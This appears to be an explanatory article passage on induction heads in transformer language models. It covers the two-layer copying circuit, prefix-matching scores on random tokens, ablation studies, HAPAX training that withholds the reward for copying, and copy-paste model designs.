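The lookup rule predicts f. In a transformer, two attention heads in different layers can carry out this rule together. The first, called a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and adds a record of the letter there. Every position then holds its own letter and a mark for its predecessor:

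| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | q | f | z | m | q |
| Mark | none | q | f | z | m |

The second is the induction head. At position 5, it compares the current letter, q, with the marks on earlier positions and finds a match at position 2. It then copies that position's own letter, f, and raises the score of f as the next letter.

The circuit needs two layers because position 2 initially holds only f, with nothing to connect it to q (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025). One layer has to add the mark before another can match it. Olsson and colleagues tested this by altering transformers so that their heads could match against a blend of each token and the one before it. One-layer models normally never develop induction heads, but with this change their use of context improved in the same way as in deeper models. The need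 for two layers also explains why Song and colleagues' one-layer model never learned to copy.

Neither step depends on which letters are in the string, so the same weights would complete "x p v c x" with p. (The circuit does need a usable internal representation of every token, which rare tokens may lack.)

Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a different circuit, which uses positions. An earlier head finds the first q and fetches its position number, 1, and the induction head then attends to the next position, 2. The two circuits make identical predictions on this string, but the position-based one relies on the model's position codes, so it might fail at positions that were rare in training.

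### Defining a head by its behaviour on random tokens

Tracing a circuit through the weights of a large model is laborious, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's score (copying). To measure prefix matching, they generated 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, and showed the model the sequence four times in a row. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to the tokens an induction head should attend to.

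The random tokens serve the same purpose as random plaintext in the cipher test. In ordinary text, a head might attend from "the" to an earlier "cat" because nouns often follow "the". That head would look like an induction head even if "cat" had never followed "the" in the prompt. On repeated random tokens, a head that relied on such regularities would score low.

The term "induction head" now has two definitions, and *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay by an interpretability researcher, argues that readers often mix them up. The earlier definition comes from an Anthropic paper that described the two-step circuit in a two-layer, attention-only model. The later one covers any head with the right behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it. A high score for that behaviour in a model with billions of parameters therefore doesn't show that the head uses the two-step circuit.

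The simple description is incomplete even in a two-layer model. In a replication published alongside the work of Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced each head's attention pattern with one generated by an idealised rule. For the previous-token head, the rule recovered 99% of the performance that the model lost without the head. For the induction head, a rule that attended to exact one-token matches, or to the first token if there were none, recovered about 65%, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution must have come from something else.

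The essay also warns that random text can hide what a head normally does, because a head with a more complicated job may fall back on copying when the text has no other useful pattern. Olsson and colleagues had found such heads in a 13-billion-parameter model. One helped to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in the other language that should be translated next. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These heads had prefix-matching scores of 0.85 and 0.94, higher than the 0.75 of a head that mainly copied text word for word.

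The induction score can also miss heads that depend heavily on distant context. In a comment under the essay, its author reports that some of these heads in GPT-2 small score low. Although a high score on random tokens is good evidence that a head can copy without n-gram memory, it reveals little about what the head does the rest of the time.

### Removing the heads

Ablation can test whether a model needs induction heads. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that almost all in-context learning came from these heads. They measured in-context learning broadly, as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They did not ablate heads in their larger models.

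Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested two larger models on tasks learned from examples. They ranked every head by its prefix-matching score on random tokens, then ablated the top 1% (about ten of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B) or 3%. For comparison, they also ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

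Three of the tasks used random letters. In one, the model had to label strings such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and strings with no pattern as "Bar". The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy after ten examples; guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
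| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 50.7% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs (fruit and animal, or furniture and profession) | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

Literal lookup can't solve these tasks because the letters in a new string almost never match those in an earlier example. Heads that are unusually good at copying random tokens therefore also contribute to tasks that depend on more abstract similarity. InternLM2-20B, a larger model, showed the same pattern with smaller drops in accuracy. Without the top 1% of its heads, its accuracy on repetition fell from 88.1% to 73.4%.

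Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only the attention pattern that defines them, in which a token attends to whatever followed similar tokens. Blocking it in the top 1% of heads reduced Llama's accuracy on repetition to 65.3%, most of the way to the 59.7% it scored without those heads. Most of the damage therefore came from losing this attention pattern rather than any other function of the heads. But on the letter tasks, the block covered only labels, colons and line breaks, so the heads may have been retrieving the right label after other parts of the model had identified the pattern in the letters.

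The results extend to ordinary language. On SUBJ, which asks whether a sentence is subjective, removing the top 1% of heads cut the benefit of ten examples by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. Crosbie and Shutova accept that ablation can show that induction heads matter without ruling out a role for other components.

### Recalling a list in order

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to pure copying in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*. They showed models ten lists of 14 random capital letters. Each of the first nine was followed by a copy, and the model had to copy the tenth. The table shows the probability that the model, after recalling one letter, produced the next letter in the list, before and after the researchers removed induction heads or random heads. The induction heads were those that scored highest on repeated random tokens, and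 the random heads came from outside the top 300.

| Model | Intact | 50 induction heads removed | 50 random heads removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

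Removing 50 induction heads left the instruct models hardly able to recall the list in order, while removing 50 random heads did little or no harm. Removing 100 random heads also made recall collapse in most models, so testing only that number might have suggested that induction heads matter no more than other heads. The original Llama model fits the pattern less well. With 25 heads removed, it did slightly worse without random heads (0.46) than without induction heads (0.54). Each condition used only 50 prompts and results varied widely between them, so small differences mean little.

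A second experiment shows how much copying depends on the prompt. Bajaj and colleagues gave models 500 common English words in random order, then repeated the word from the middle of the list. Llama-3.1-8B gave the word that had followed it in the list an average probability of only 0.1%, less than the 0.2% it would get from an even split across the 500 words. In Niu and colleagues' test, the same model correctly completed 92% of one-token repeats, in prompts only 13 tokens long. The two studies measured different things, but the contrast is large. The model doesn't always copy, even though it has heads that can. Perhaps a single repeated word has less effect after hundreds of words without a repeat.

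### Choosing among several matches

The two-step circuit has no way to choose when a token has appeared several times with different successors. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that can. They picked a few random tokens, arranged them into fixed blocks in different orders, and strung the blocks together at random. Suppose the blocks are "b c a" and "c b a", and the prompt reads:

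`b c a c b a b c`

The last c has two earlier matches, first in the sequence b c a and then in a c b. A head that matches only c would divide its attention between a and b. Since the last c also comes after b, the wider context favours a.

Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict such sequences from the prompt. Some induction heads in their later layers attended mostly to the successor from the right kind of block, while others in earlier layers did not distinguish between blocks. When Saanum and colleagues removed all the induction heads, the two smaller models performed at chance and the largest did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

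The researchers then traced where one of the later induction heads got its information about context. The head just before it in the 1.5-billion-parameter model looked like an ordinary previous-token head, since it always attended one token back. When they removed this earlier head, the induction head still attended mainly to successors but almost completely lost its ability to pick the ones from the right context. Under the simple account, it should have been unable to find successors at all. Saanum and colleagues suggest that such previous-token heads pass context along from token to token, so a head that attends only one place back can still carry information from further away.

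The same ability is useful in English. In a text that mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, a later head in the same model favoured "Antonio" after a sentence about the Alamo, which is in San Antonio. An earlier induction head attended about equally to both names. Both heads score highly on an ordinary repeated random string, where each token has only one successor, so that test doesn't distinguish them.

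### Training a model without rewarding copying

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. Part of their evidence was that, in models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, usually between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and over 75% of the final improvement from context appeared in the same period. They acknowledge that some other change might have caused both.

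A more direct test is to discourage copying during training and see which abilities still develop. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, did this with a method they call HAPAX. They trained two models with a billion parameters on The Pile. One was ordinary. For the other, they ignored the model's prediction of any token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same context. Consider this text:

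`the cat sat still the cat sat up`

The second "cat" and the second "sat" complete pairs that have already occurred, so they don't count towards the loss. Every other token counts, including "up", where a lookup rule would wrongly predict "still". HAPAX excluded 31.7% of all tokens from the loss.

The method leaves out from the training loss every token that one-token lookup would predict correctly and keeps those it would get wrong, so training penalises lookup as well as removing the reward for copying. As expected, the HAPAX model became worse at repeating passages of natural text as training went on.

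The model was given 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and had to predict the 25th. Its accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. It also did worse on most tasks whose answer is somewhere in the prompt, such as picking the first item from a list. The two models differed by a statistically significant amount on 19 of 28 such tasks, and the ordinary model was better on 17 of those 19.

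Tasks that require a new answer gave more mixed results. The table shows some of the largest differences when the prompt contained five examples.

| Task | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Put a verb in the past tense | 54.6% | 78.8% |
| Capitalise the first letter | 38.5% | 68.6% |
| Name a country's capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Judge the sentiment of a text | 64.1% | 15.8% |
| Name the topic of a news story | 34.5% | 7.4% |
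| Name a musician's instrument | 23.7% | 1.4% |

Across 34 tasks, including eight in translation, the HAPAX model's performance differed from the comparison model's by a statistically significant amount on 21, and it was better on 13 of those. If all in-context learning depended on copying, it should have done worse on almost every task. It did well even though it received no training signal from about a third of the tokens.

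Şahin and colleagues think that several of the losses come from tasks with few possible answers. The last task has only four possible instruments, so the right one often appears in the examples and copying helps. When they removed every example with the right answer, the HAPAX model did better on 20 of the 21 tasks that showed a significant difference. This probably exaggerates its advantage, because the remaining examples contain only answers that are wrong for the question being tested, and a model that tends to copy is more likely to repeat them. Still, the original losses are real, and ordinary classification usually repeats its labels.

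The HAPAX model also did badly on Olsson and colleagues' measure. It predicted the 500th token less well than the 50th, although it could still learn many tasks from examples. When Şahin and colleagues looked only at tokens that copying could not predict, the HAPAX model gained slightly more from context than the ordinary one, and this ability developed gradually. The sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues saw therefore seems to come mainly from literal copying. Şahin and colleagues also cite earlier findings that removing "function vector heads", which help a model apply the task shown in the examples, harms few-shot performance more than removing induction heads does.

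HAPAX did not eliminate induction heads. The ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores averaged 40%, compared with 61% in the ordinary model, and one scored close to 100%. But six of the ten lowered the probability of the correct token, so the model could evidently find the earlier match and then suppress it. Its low score on repeated random tokens therefore partly reflected what training had penalised, and does not show that the model was unable to find matches, let alone unable to learn from examples.

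Both models were small and lightly trained, and neither scored above 3% on synonyms or antonyms, so the experiment provides little evidence about harder tasks. When Şahin and colleagues also left out near-matches, ignoring 52.5% of tokens, performance fell on most of the non-translation tasks. That could be due to losing so much training text or to losing inexact copying.

### Giving copying its own component

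A more recent design makes copying easier instead of discouraging it. The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* have the usual output, which scores every token in the vocabulary, and a second one that points to earlier positions in the prompt. The final prediction mixes the two:

P(token) = (1 − λ) × P_vocabulary(token) + λ × P_copy(token)

Here λ is the weight the model gives to copying at that moment. Suppose the copying component puts 70% of its weight on one earlier k, 20% on another and 10% on a p, so it gives k a probability of 90%. If the ordinary output gives k a probability of 4% and λ is 0.6, the final probability of k is 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 90%, or about 56%.

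The models needed no special supervision to learn when to copy. A version with 1.7 billion parameters and full attention reached the ordinary model's final loss in four-fifths of the training. The effect on retrieval was much larger in models whose attention layers reach back only 256 tokens. Such a model found a seven-digit number hidden in a long text 14.3% of the time without the new component and 99.4% of the time with it.

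With an added copying component, the models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* relied on fewer induction heads in their main layers, which suggests that the component had taken over some of the copying. They also got better at predicting tokens they did not copy. The paper attributes most of this gain to better training. A model's usual output layer discards much of the training signal on its way back to the earlier layers, and the copying component gives the signal a second route. The gain therefore doesn't show that other abilities depend on copying, and it need not conflict with HAPAX, where discouraging copying helped on some tasks.

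A separate component could also make tests on random text easier to interpret, because λ measures how much of a prediction came from pointing at the prompt. A high λ on a repeated random string would be direct evidence of copying, but a low λ would not rule out copying, since the main layers can still copy through the ordinary output.

### When other parts matter as much

An ablation shows that a model needs a part, but not what the part does. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) removed the top induction head from small open models and measured how much worse they became at completing repeated sequences. In Pythia-70M, the score fell by 1.41. Removing the feed-forward block in the same layer lowered it by 2.16, even though that block processes each position without direct access to other tokens.

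This result counts against treating the drop after a head's removal as a measure of how much that head contributes, because two parts can each cause a large drop if the model needs both. The result doesn't mean that the feed-forward block does the copying. The block has about 16 times as many weights as one head in that model, and removing it changes the input to every later layer. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* also reports that a two-layer model with no feed-forward blocks can learn a similar lookup task.

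Heads in the GPT-2 family scored highly on repeated random tokens, but Saldaña Ulloa found that removing the top-scoring head had a weak effect or no statistically significant effect. Other heads may have been able to do the same job, and Olsson and colleagues note that removing heads one at a time can hide their importance in such cases. They also could not explain why removing one head in a six-layer model, which was not an induction head, changed the model's predictions in much the same way as undoing the sudden improvement early in training.

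Saldaña Ulloa also tested whether an induction head carries a model's knowledge of spelling. Pythia-160M predicts real words better than illegal strings of consonants, and removing its top induction head barely changed the difference, from 4.32 to 4.36 bits per byte. This is only weak evidence that the model keeps its copying procedure and its letter statistics in separate parts, because the measure mostly reflects how the tokeniser splits the strings. The difference was already 5.88 bits per byte before training. Repeating the ablation with real words and illegal strings that split into the same number of tokens would be a fairer test.
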